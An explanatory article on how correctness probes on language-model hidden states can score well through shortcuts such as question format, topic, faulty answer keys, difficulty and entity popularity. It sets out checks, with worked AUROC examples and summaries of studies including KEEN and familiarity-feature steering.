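# Shortcut features in probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct

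## What a correctness probe measures and how a shortcut raises its score

A correctness probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether the model's answer to a question is right. A language model breaks its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, often with a few thousand numbers, called the hidden state. Everything the model writes next depends on these vectors, so researchers search them for information that doesn't appear in the text.

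A system with a reliable probe could withhold a doubtful answer or pass the question to a person. Many researchers also treat a probe's high score as evidence that the model internally knows when it is wrong, since the probe can sort right answers from wrong ones using hidden states. Shortcut features weaken this argument. A shortcut feature is a property of the question, the answer text or the dataset that correlates with correctness in the test data but is not a state of the model about its own reliability. For example, a probe may predict well because the model tends to get long questions wrong, and its success is then no evidence that the model represents its own chance of being right.

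Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a model at Anthropic to estimate the probability that it could answer a given question. On held-out trivia, the estimates separated the questions it could answer from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network on the hidden states of two open models as these read short factual statements. On topics kept out of its training, the network told true statements from false ones with an average accuracy of 71% to 83%, depending on the model. Kadavath and colleagues had already noted in a footnote that their estimate might reflect how hard a question is in general rather than whether this model knows the answer.

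### How researchers build a probe

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) gave six open models trivia questions from the public TriviaQA collection and saved each model's hidden state at the last token of the question. Each model then wrote its answer, which they marked right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. They averaged the hidden states that had led to right answers (μ_right) and those that had led to wrong ones (μ_wrong), and took the difference as a direction, w = μ_right − μ_wrong. A new question gets the score (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖, where h is its hidden state and μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A higher score means that h lies further in the direction of the right answers.

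The direction differs across a model's dozens of layers, so they set aside 10,000 questions used only to choose the layer. Early layers did poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle of the network. They then fitted the direction on four fifths of the remaining questions, scored the last fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had been scored. For Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, the held-out AUROC on trivia was 0.804. Using 2,560 questions gave about the same result as using all 48,540.

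Others replace the averaging with logistic regression, which gives each number in the hidden state a weight and adjusts the weights so that the weighted sum best predicts the labels. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, fitted such a probe to the last question token at every fifth layer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, first compressed each hidden state to its 16 main directions of variation. Both kinds of probe are linear, meaning the score is a weighted sum. Azaria and Mitchell used a network with three hidden layers instead.

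Several routine choices can raise a probe's score even without a shortcut in the questions. If a dataset has several answers per question, a random split puts answers to the same question in both the training and test data. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, traced inflated results in earlier work on the same model to this kind of leak, and now splits by question. Choosing the best layer on the test data also raises the score slightly. Kazei points out that the best probe from 29 layers will, on average, score slightly higher than the best of four candidate baselines, even when there is no signal.

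The labels can also be unreliable. When Kirin limited a small reasoning model to 224 tokens on school mathematics problems, 60.6% of its answers counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that a program could parse were correct. Many answers had been labeled wrong because the model reached the token limit, and a probe trained on those labels would have learned to predict long solutions.

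### Before or after the answer

A pre-answer probe reads the hidden state before the model generates any answer token. The trivia probes above work this way, and the approach also works for programming. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting whether code will pass its tests before the model has written any of it, while prompt length alone gives 0.657.

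A post-answer probe reads hidden states during or after the answer, and its performance depends a good deal on which token it reads. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) defines the "exact answer tokens" as those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct. In a test on Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probes detected errors best at those tokens.

Pre-answer and post-answer probes are open to different shortcuts. A pre-answer probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the question, which is the same whatever the model goes on to write, so it can distinguish between questions but gives every possible answer to a question the same score. A post-answer probe can score those answers differently, but its input also carries their wording. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) restricted their study to pre-answer probes for this reason, arguing in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination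 Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* that the task drifts towards reading comprehension once the classifier has both the question and the answer.

When a model reasons at length, it is easy to misjudge where its answer first appears. Kirin at first treated everything above the line marked as the final answer as reasoning, but an audit of 1,557 answers to logic questions showed that 56% had already stated the correct conclusion above that line. A probe reading such text may be checking an answer already given, so its AUROC is weak evidence that it can forecast correctness.

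### What AUROC counts

To compute AUROC, take every possible pair of one right answer and one wrong answer from the held-out data and check which has the higher score:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / (right answers × wrong answers)

Researchers prefer AUROC to accuracy because accuracy depends on how often the model is right and on the cut-off between predicting "right" and predicting "wrong". In Kazei's benchmark of 784 questions, the model Qwen3-1.7B answered 30% correctly, so a classifier that always predicts failure is 70% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5. A poor cut-off can also make accuracy understate how well a classifier separates true from false. Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier on 245 sentences that the model OPT-6.7b had written. With the last layer as input, the classifier's accuracy was 62% and its AUROC 0.76. It labelled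 about 70% of the sentences true when just under half were. When they used some of the sentences to choose a better cut-off, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

However, most tests of pre-answer probes use data with one answer per question, so each pair of correct and incorrect answers that AUROC compares comes from two different questions. A probe can therefore raise its AUROC by detecting differences between those questions.

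### Question-side and model-side information

Seo and colleagues describe a hidden state as a mixture of two kinds of information. Question-side information is what any competent reader could extract from the question, such as its topic, format and approximate difficulty. Model-side information, such as whether the model has retrieved the fact it needs, exists only in that model's internal state. Ashuach and colleagues make the same distinction but call the two kinds public and private. Only model-side information bears on whether a model can detect its own errors.

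The fitting procedure does not make this distinction. It takes vectors and labels and finds the weights that reduce the error on the labels, whatever information those weights pick up. Seo and colleagues argue that classifiers tend to rely on the question-side part because it is the easier cue. A model represents a question's format clearly because it must use the format to reply, while a trace of failed retrieval may be faint or confined to a few layers.

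A question-side probe still learns something true about the model, for instance that it does badly on open questions. But the probe learns this from the labels, which the researchers produced by grading the answers. It uses the hidden state only to recognize that a question is open. Kirin compares this to a teacher who predicts a wrong answer whenever the problem is hard, and who will often be right without watching the student.

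### A worked example with 200 questions

Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right, then answers 100 open questions and gets 30 right. Its 110 right answers and 90 wrong ones form 110 × 90 = 9,900 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A probe that has learned to detect only the question type gives every yes/no question the same high score and every open question the same low score.

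| Right answer comes from | Wrong answer comes from | Pairs | Credit to the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| a yes/no question | an open question | 80 × 70 = 5,600 | 5,600 (all won) |
| a yes/no question | a yes/no question | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | 800 (all tied) |
| an open question | an open question | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | 1,050 (all tied) |
| an open question | a yes/no question | 30 × 20 = 600 | 0 (all lost) |
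| Total | | 9,900 | 7,450 |

The AUROC is 7,450 / 9,900, or about 0.75, which many people would report as a respectable result for a correctness probe. The probe scores exactly 0.5 on the yes/no questions alone and on the open questions alone, so it cannot distinguish the 80 right yes/no answers from the 20 wrong ones. Its overall score is above 0.5 only because of the 6,200 pairs that compare a yes/no answer with an open one, where it ranks the right answer higher 90% of the time.

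A second probe ignores question type and reads a real but modest signal from the model, which lets it rank the correct answer above the incorrect one in 70% of pairs of every kind. Its AUROC is 0.70, below the first probe's 0.75, so choosing by AUROC would mean discarding the probe that reads the model's signal. A third probe has both abilities. It always ranks yes/no questions above open ones and ranks 70% of the pairs within each type correctly, so its AUROC is (5,600 + 0.7 × 3,700) / 9,900, or about 0.83. This is only 0.08 higher than the first probe's AUROC, though the share of within-type pairs ranked correctly is 70% instead of 50%.

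The averaging recipe described earlier leads straight to the first of these probes. Yes/no questions account for 80 of the 110 right answers, or 73%, and for 20 of the 90 wrong ones, or 22%. Assume that within each type the hidden states behind right and wrong answers have the same average, so that the averages differ by type and nothing else. Subtracting the wrong average from the right one then gives

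w = (0.73 − 0.22) × (average yes/no state − average open state),

which is about half of the vector that runs from open questions to yes/no questions. The "correctness direction" is a question-type direction.

Real success rates can be nearly as lopsided. Seo and colleagues found that LLaMA-3-8B, on the question set Mintaka, correctly answered 73% of the yes/no questions and 40% of those asking for a number. On a test with equal numbers of the two, a probe that detected only the question type would get an AUROC of 0.67. Its AUROC would drop to 0.5 if users stopped asking yes/no questions, which is the practical reason to find out which features a probe uses before relying on it.

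### The auditor's questions

Anyone judging a probe can ask five questions about it. They are ordered from those that inspecting the data can answer to those that need new experiments, and a good result on one does not make the next unnecessary.

1. What does the question give away? Group the test questions by type, topic and anything else that a stranger could read off them, and compare the model's success rates across the groups. Rates as far apart as 80% and 30% are a warning before anyone trains a probe.
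2. What does the answer text give away? This concerns post-answer probes, whose hidden states also reflect the length and phrasing of what the model wrote.
3. What does a baseline without the model achieve? Train a predictor on the question text, or on the question and answer as text, with the same labels and the same split. Kazei counts only a probe's margin over the strongest such baseline as evidence of model-internal information, and the baselines can be strong: a small text encoder that had no access to the answering model reached AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.83 on the six datasets that Seo and colleagues tried.
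4. What do another model's hidden states achieve? An external probe predicts the first model's correctness from the states of a second model reading the same question. If it does equally well, the first model's own states have yet to show anything private, although Ashuach and colleagues warn that models tend to fail on the same questions, which flatters the external probe.
5. What remains within one question? Take a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so that type, topic and difficulty are equal, and check whether the probe still ranks the right one higher. A pre-answer probe cannot take this test, because it scores both answers alike; the nearest substitute is to compare questions of the same type and similar difficulty.

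## What the question gives away: topic, format, faulty labels and difficulty

A probe can use a property of the question as a shortcut when the hidden state encodes that property and the model's success rate varies with it. The success rate can vary because of uneven training data, lucky guesses, a faulty answer key or the difficulty of the question. The remedy depends on the cause, so each shortcut needs its own check.

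### Topic

Language models are trained on much more text about some subjects than others, and their accuracy varies accordingly. A probe that recognises the subject can therefore predict success without any information about the particular fact. Seo and colleagues examined this in ParaRel, a collection of 25,133 short factual prompts in 31 domains, such as people's fields of work. LLaMA-3-8B answered about half of the prompts correctly overall, but its accuracy in individual domains tended towards 0 or 1, so a probe could usually predict the outcome from the domain alone.

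Pooling datasets makes the problem worse. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false answers, reports that small models gave wrong answers to 93% of the questions in TruthfulQA (a set of adversarial questions), 74% of the open questions in Natural Questions, and 2.5% of those in ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test. On an equal mix of the three, a probe that recognised only which dataset a question came from would have an AUROC of about 0.91.

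Seo and colleagues illustrate how the shortcut fails with a hypothetical model that knows little history but a lot about Abraham Lincoln. A person in that position would notice that they know about Lincoln, but a probe that has learned to associate history with wrong answers will predict a wrong answer to every question about him. This hardly lowers the overall AUROC, because such exceptions are rare in a domain where the model is weak. But a user who wants to know whether to trust a particular answer needs the probe to get the exceptions right.

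To detect the shortcut, researchers can fit a predictor on the topic tag alone. Its AUROC shows how well topic predicts correctness on that test set. They can then compute the probe's AUROC separately within each topic. If it drops close to 0.5, the probe was mostly distinguishing topics.

One way to remove the cue is to train on some topics and test on others. Seo and colleagues trained on 15 ParaRel domains and tested on the other 16, and the AUROC of their probe on LLaMA-3-8B fell from 0.89 to 0.70. For Mintaka, a set of 20,000 trivia questions, they trained on books, films, music and sport and tested on history, politics, geography and video games.

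A classifier can do worse in a new field for more than one reason. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers to predict errors from the activity of individual neurons in five small models. The average AUROC was 0.783 within the field a classifier was trained on and 0.563 in other fields. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that errors in different fields involve different neurons. But their six fields also differ in task. The tasks include answering trivia questions, judging the sentiment of financial text, and deciding whether code is vulnerable. A classifier could have learned habits of the model that matter in only one of these tasks. Splitting a single dataset by topic keeps the task the same and so leaves fewer possible explanations, though a genuine signal from the model might still look different in history and in sport. Scoring within each topic avoids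 that problem, provided each topic has enough right and wrong answers.

### Format

A model that knows nothing will get about half of yes/no questions right by guessing, a quarter of questions with four options, and almost no open questions. Seo and colleagues found that LLaMA-3-8B's success rate on Mintaka was 40% when the answer was a number, 55% for a named entity, 60% for a date, 63% for another short string, and 73% for yes or no.

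If the five types were equally common, a probe that detected only the type would have an AUROC of about 0.62. Without the yes/no and numerical questions, its AUROC would be about 0.54. Seo and colleagues dropped those two types from Mintaka. They also dropped the comparison questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Comparison questions ask for a yes or no or for a choice between two named options. Their probe's AUROC then fell from 0.81 to 0.73 on HotpotQA but only from 0.77 to 0.76 on Mintaka, so either format contributed little on Mintaka or the probe could use other cues in its place.

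Yes/no questions also make the labels less reliable, because a model can guess the right answer. Suppose that LLaMA-3-8B either knows the answer to a yes/no question or guesses at random. Half of its guesses would be wrong, so its 27% of wrong answers imply that another 27% were right by luck and that it knew only 46%. More than a third of its right answers would then be lucky guesses. Even a probe that perfectly detected whether the model knew the answer would have an AUROC of only about 0.8 on these questions, because it could not tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Rewriting the questions as open-ended ones removes both the shortcut and the lucky labels.

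The format shortcut is easy to detect. If a dataset doesn't label question types, the first words of a question ("Is", "How many", "Who") usually show its type. Anyone who mixes benchmarks should also check the number of answer options, since a topic can look easy only because its questions are multiple-choice.

### Faulty answer keys and facts that change

A low success rate in some domain may come from faults in the answer key rather than from the model. ParaRel's key accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field of work, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a model that correctly answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. If this happens with many people, most answers to questions about someone's field of work will be labelled "wrong", and the probe can learn to predict failure on such questions because of the faulty key. Seo and colleagues found the same fault in SimpleQuestions,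 where the key has a single title for a question that asks for a TV action show.

Correcting the answer key lowers the AUROC of a probe that relies on this shortcut. A team that sees the drop might think the correction was wrong, but the earlier score was inflated.

The easiest way to find faulty labels is to read the answers marked wrong, starting with the domains or relations that have the lowest success rates. If many of those answers are true, the answer key is at fault. It also helps to run a much stronger model on the same questions. If it does no better in some domain, the problem there may lie more with the key than with either model. This check should come before any conclusion about topic, because a skew like ParaRel's can come from answers missing from the key as well as from knowledge missing from the model.

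To avoid marking correct answers wrong, a dataset can list every acceptable answer or narrow each question until only one remains. Mintaka narrows its questions. One asks for the director of *Goodfellas* and adds that this person attended New York University's film school. The extra condition matters little to someone who knows the answer, but it makes a true answer less likely to be missing from the key.

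Labels can also be wrong because the correct answer changes over time. Seo and colleagues give the examples "How old is Barack Obama?" and "When did the most recent pandemic occur?", and report questions of this kind in Mintaka, TruthfulQA and HaluEval, a benchmark of false answers. The answer key may date from a different time than the model's training text, so a model can be marked wrong for an answer that was true when its training ended, or for one that is true today. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) compared facts that change over time with facts that do not in six language models, and consistently found differences in the models' confidence and internal representations. A probe can use these differences to predict failure on questions about changing facts without detecting whether the model has the right answer.

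Researchers can check for outdated labels by tagging the questions whose answer would be different in another year and comparing the model's success rate on them with its success rate on the rest. Putting a date in the question usually solves the problem. The answer to "How old was Barack Obama on 1 January 2020?" never changes, so a model that gets it wrong has made a real mistake.

### Questions that nobody can answer

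Some datasets contain questions with no correct answer, such as "What color do you like?". A grader might accept "blue" as a sensible reply or reject it because a language model has no favourite colour. Whichever rule the grader follows, answers to such questions tend to get the same label, so a probe can predict the label just by detecting the type of question.

Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) built SelfAware, a dataset of answerable and unanswerable questions, for *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* They collected 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora, had three analysts judge each one independently, and kept the 1,032 that all three considered unanswerable. In a sample of 100, 27 were matters of personal taste, 25 lacked a scientific consensus and 23 were philosophical. The rest were about an imagined future or were math problems with too many unknowns.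 The team then added 2,337 answerable questions from three existing collections, choosing those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones. They measured what they called self-knowledge by checking whether a model's written reply expressed uncertainty. GPT-4 reached 75% on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Two volunteers, who had half an hour to judge 100 questions, averaged 85%.

SelfAware's labels don't depend on the model, which is a problem for testing a correctness probe. Seo and colleagues give the example "Do you like to go to the mountains?", which SelfAware counts as unanswerable for a model with one billion parameters, a model with 70 billion or a person. The analysts chose the label before any model saw the question, so it cannot contain information about the model. The volunteers reached 85% by reading the questions carefully, and a high probe score on SelfAware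 reflects the same ability to classify questions from their text.

The wording also makes the task easier. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier only on which words each question contains, with more weight on rare words (TF-IDF). It separated SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.94. It did equally well on KUQ, a second dataset with unknowable questions, and a classifier trained on either dataset reached 0.89 to 0.91 on the other. In both, the answerable questions come from collections of factual questions and the unanswerable ones from other sources, so the label coincides with a style of writing.

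Kamiński and colleagues also trained probes on the hidden states of six open models. The probes had an AUROC of about 0.995 on SelfAware but only 0.46 to 0.57 on SUM, a set of mathematics problems, some of which cannot be solved from the information given. The researchers then used residualisation, which uses regression to remove the part of the hidden state that the words predict. The probes still scored 0.81 to 0.92 on SelfAware, so they had picked up more than vocabulary. Kamiński and colleagues caution that residualisation reduces the effect of the two sources but does not eliminate it.

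Matched pairs are a better remedy. SUM contains answerable problems and minimally edited versions that are unanswerable, so the two classes use nearly the same words. The word-based classifier scored 0.24 there, worse than guessing, probably because the training data contained near-copies of test problems with the opposite label. The probes scored far higher, so they detect something about the missing information that a word count cannot. This is useful for deciding when to ask a user for more detail. But a problem with a missing quantity is unsolvable for every model, so this is still information about the question. A test of whether a model knows when it is wrong should exclude unanswerable questions or report them separately.

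### Difficulty for people, for models in general and for this model

Models fail more often on hard questions, so a probe that detects difficulty will have a high AUROC. "Difficulty" can mean how often people fail a question, how often a wide range of models fail it, or how often the probed model fails it over repeated attempts. Only the first two count as shortcuts.

To see why, let s(q) be the probed model's success rate on a question q, and let g(q) be the average success rate of many models on it. Then

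s(q) = g(q) + d(q),

where d(q) is how much better or worse this model does than models in general. The value of g(q) is the same whichever model is answering. If nine models in ten answer a question correctly and the probed model always fails it, then g = 0.9 and d = −0.9. A probe that reads only g will predict success on that question, where a warning would be most useful. It can still have a high AUROC if the test set runs from very easy questions to nearly impossible ones. Difficulty for people works in the same way, since it too stays the same when the model changes.

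A pre-answer probe is supposed to predict the success rate s(q), so s(q) is not a shortcut. Predicting it well is still weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the prediction may rest entirely on g(q). Part of d(q) may also be predictable from the question. For example, if a model is unusually weak in history, d(q) is negative on most history questions, and a probe can predict that from the topic alone.

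Hidden states contain a great deal of information about how difficult a question is for people. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 60 models to predict the difficulty of 500 problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students. Each problem had a difficulty score derived from students' results. They measured how well the predicted order of difficulty matched the real one with the Spearman correlation (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The best probe reached 0.88, and a probe on a model with only half a billion parameters reached 0.84, which suggests that almost any reader of a problem can tell how difficult it is for people. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that a linear probe can recover the difficulty of mathematics problems from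 the final token.

Difficulty for models in general was harder to decode. Lugoloobi and Russell used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with difficulty scores based on the success rates of other language models, and their best correlation was 0.58. They suggest that models represent difficulty for people better than difficulty for models, but the student-based and model-based scores cover different problems, so the results are only roughly comparable. Model-based scores also become outdated quickly. When they trained a small mathematics model further, in a single run that raised its accuracy on a standard test from 65% to 76%, probes for the model-based scores lost up to half of their performance in some layers, while probes for the student-based scores held steady or improved.

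In *The LLM Already Knows*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how difficult a question is for the probed model itself. They had two models answer each question three times and called a question easy for a model if all three of its answers were right. They then trained a small network to estimate, from the hidden state at each token of an answer, how good the finished answer would be. At test time the network used only the state before the first answer token. Its AUROC was above 0.9 on MMBench and ScienceQA, two broad sets that include questions about images, but about 0.67 on GSM8K and 0.71 to 0.73 on StrategyQA, which has only yes/no questions.

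These labels come from the probed model's own attempts, but the experiments do not separate g from d. Zhu and colleagues compared their network with language models that judge difficulty from the question, and the network did better on all six main datasets. AUROC ranged from 0.38 to 0.68 for a judge with no training for the task, and from 0.37 to 0.79 for two judges fine-tuned for it. Several of these scores are worse than guessing, even for the fine-tuned judges, so the comparison does not show that correctness is hard to predict from the question alone. The pattern across datasets would also fit a probe that relies on topic and format, which vary more in the broad datasets, although success on reasoning problems may be harder to predict in advance.

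They also trained the network on one model's hidden states and applied it to another's, and the AUROC on StrategyQA was about 0.5. This is not evidence of a model-specific signal, because two models arrange information differently in their hidden states. A network fitted to one would probably fail on the other even if both recorded the same general difficulty.

Keeping the questions fixed and changing the label gives a cleaner comparison. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) did this with AMC problems, predicting the students' difficulty score and the probed model's own success rate over 5 or 50 attempts. They used two Qwen models specialised in mathematics and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the range of Spearman correlations across these five settings.

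| Predictor | Difficulty for students | The model's own success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.83–0.87 | 0.40–0.64 |
| Words of the question (TF-IDF) | 0.72–0.74 | 0.25–0.47 |
| Length of the question | 0.15 | 0.19–0.30 |

The probes predicted both labels better than the words did, but they predicted difficulty for students much more accurately than the model's own success rate. The gap grew with reasoning effort. When GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high effort, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40. Part of this drop may be statistical, because success rates vary little when a model solves most problems, and five attempts per problem give only a rough estimate of each rate.

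Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that the probe predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the students' scores did. They conclude that models encode their own notion of difficulty. The result shows that the probe detects more than how hard a problem is for people. But they did not compare the probe with other models' success rates on the same problems, so it could still be detecting how hard a problem is for models in general.

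Seo and colleagues expect difficulty to matter little in practice, because questions within one dataset tend to be about equally hard. That may be true of collections of simple factual questions, but the AMC problems vary in difficulty, and how hard they are for students can be estimated fairly well from their words alone.

Researchers can test whether a probe relies on question difficulty by using a difficulty score that does not come from the probed model, such as students' results or the share of a panel of other models that answers correctly. They can check how well this score alone predicts the model's success, then compute the probe's AUROC among questions with similar scores. To remove the shortcut, they can keep only the questions on which models of similar strength disagree. General difficulty is of little use for predicting the model's success on these questions, so the probe has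 to predict whether this particular model is right.

Chiu and Liu (2026), in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, tested this more directly by asking whether a probe can choose between several attempts at the same task. Diffusion language models start with a fully masked answer and fill it in over many steps, so each random starting point can lead to a different answer. Before the first step, their probes already predicted success with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, and on most tasks a probe on an ordinary language model given the same prompt did about as well. They then gave each task in a set of structured-data problems five random starts, scored each with the probe after one step, and finished only the highest-scoring one. The success rate did not improve, because the probe could predict which tasks were hard but not which attempt would succeed.

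## Popularity of the person or thing asked about

Language models learn facts from text, so they answer questions about Napoleon more reliably than questions about a minor officer in his army, about whom far less has been written. The hidden state at the end of a name carries information about how familiar the name is to the model. A probe can therefore predict that the model will answer correctly by detecting a familiar name, without detecting whether the answer is right.

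Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, made an early systematic study of how a model's accuracy depends on the popularity of the subject. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object (such as a film, "director" and a person). Earlier question sets mostly concern famous subjects, so Mallen and colleagues sampled facts about subjects of widely varying popularity. They tested ten models on the questions, the largest being a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

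GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. Two much smaller models scored 15% and 16% on those 4,000, so size made little difference there, but larger models did clearly better on subjects whose Wikipedia pages had more than about 10,000 views a month. As a result, the correlation between the logarithm of a subject's popularity and a correct answer was about 0.4 for GPT-3 and 0.1 for one of the smallest models. Among these models, popularity predicted correctness better for the more capable ones.

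How strong a cue popularity was also depended on the relation. The models answered questions about a subject's country with high accuracy at every level of popularity, probably because a name is often a clue to the country. Their accuracy was low on questions about directors, authors and occupations, where the larger models did much better on popular subjects than on obscure ones.

Mallen and colleagues concluded that the question alone can indicate whether a model has memorised the fact. They tested this with a rule under which the model looks up a Wikipedia passage if the subject's popularity is below a threshold and otherwise answers from memory. The rule improved results on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of running GPT-3. Because it uses nothing from inside the model, the rule can serve as a baseline for probes on similar questions.

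Cheang, Chan and colleagues (*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, 2025) sorted 12,293 factual prompts into three groups by their subjects' page views. LLaMA-3-8B completed 5% of the prompts correctly in the least viewed group and 52% in the most viewed. On an equal mix of those two groups, a probe that detected only which group a prompt came from would predict correctness with an AUROC of about 0.79.

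### How researchers measure popularity

The ideal measure of popularity would count how often a subject appears in the model's training text. That count is hard to get, because it means matching names across billions of tokens, and companies often keep their training text private. Mallen and colleagues therefore used monthly Wikipedia page views, which anyone can download. Other researchers count the language editions of Wikipedia that have a page on the subject (its "sitelinks") or the statements about it in Wikidata. *ShadowBench* (2026) combines page views, number of references and article length into one score.

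Wikipedia page views are a reasonable but imperfect substitute for how familiar a subject is to a particular model. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compares them with the average log-probability that a model assigns to the tokens of a name. The Spearman correlation averaged 0.70 over 22 models and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. The choice among Wikipedia counts seems to matter less. Brzezinka (2026) found page views and sitelinks interchangeable in a pilot with 336 Polish names (*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*).

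Researchers should take the logarithm of whichever popularity count they use, because a few subjects have so many views that they would dominate a correlation with the raw counts.

All of these measures describe the subject, but a question asks for one fact about it. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) gives the example of Barack Obama's membership of a sports team, an obscure fact about a very famous person. In six collections of facts, a subject's popularity was not strongly correlated with the popularity of the particular relation for that subject. Counting the documents that mention both the subject and the answer measures a fact's popularity more closely, but a question-only baseline cannot use this count because it requires the answer.

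### KEEN: predicting accuracy from a name

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained probes to predict, from a subject's name alone, what share of questions about that subject a model will answer correctly. To test this method, called KEEN, they took 3,472 subjects from PopQA and wrote roughly five questions about each using Wikidata. They gave the model only the words "This document describes" followed by the name, without the questions, and took the hidden state at the last token of the name from three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way through the network. They rescaled and averaged the three vectors, and a linear probe turned the result into a number between 0 and 1. They trained the probe on 65% of the subjects and tested it on a separate 20%.

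The table gives the correlation between each predictor and the model's accuracy on the test subjects. The middle column is for a similar probe on the output of the model's last attention layer (attention moves information between tokens).

| Model | Page views | Attention output | KEEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Pythia 6B | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
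| LLaMA2 7B | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

KEEN's correlations are about twice as high as those of page views. Squaring the correlations shows that KEEN accounts for 34% to 46% of the variation and page views for 6% to 10%. But the table uses raw page views, which are a weaker baseline than necessary. Gottesman and Geva also tried a logarithmic version with a cut-off. KEEN still did better, but only slightly when predicting the share of true claims in each of a set of short biographies written by Vicuna 13B. The correlations with that share were 0.37 for raw page views, 0.65 for the logarithmic version and 0.66 for KEEN.

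Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence that KEEN measures more than popularity. For each of 20 subjects, they trained LLaMA2 7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject alone. On average, the model's accuracy on the chosen subject rose by 0.16, and the KEEN score, from a probe fitted before the extra training, rose by 0.18. The subject's popularity had not changed, so the probe must have detected a change in the model.

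The same experiment also exposed a weakness in KEEN. After the extra training, accuracy on other subjects fell, but their KEEN scores hardly changed. For 85 of these subjects, accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.24 while the average score went from 0.46 to 0.49. Most of the lost accuracy came back when the researchers passed the altered model's intermediate states to a late layer of the original model. The altered model still stored the information but no longer used it in its answers. Because KEEN had measured what the model stored about a subject, its score would have badly misled anyone using it to predict right answers.

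KEEN also gives one score per name. Gottesman and Geva note that it might estimate that a model will be 55% truthful about Napoleon but cannot predict that the model will fail when asked which military academy he attended.

### Switching familiarity on and off

A probe can show that hidden states contain information about familiarity, but not that the model uses it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested whether the model uses this information by changing the hidden states and observing the model's behavior. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. Each direction is a feature that can be more or less active, and researchers try to work out what it represents.

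Researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they left out the rest. They then compared how often each feature inside the models was active on known and unknown names. In the middle layers, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. One of the features for unknown names responded to invented titles such as "20 Angry Men". It was also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

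The researchers next asked the chat version of the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, 100 questions about unknown names, which it sometimes declines to answer. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it refuse almost every time. Strengthening the "known" feature slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model then made up facts about a basketball player who does not exist. When they edited the model's weights so that no layer could write to the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply. The "unknown" feature also reduced later layers' attention to the name, which the model normally uses to retrieve facts about it. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

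Brzezinka obtained a comparable result with the newer Gemma-4-12B, using 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented Polish athletes. Pushing the hidden states towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about the famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing them towards "familiar" cut refusals about the obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people it knew nothing about or who did not exist. Random changes of the same size only produced garbled text. Brzezinka applied the changes to every token the model generated, so the results show that the familiarity direction can control refusals, but not that it causes the model's ordinary refusals.

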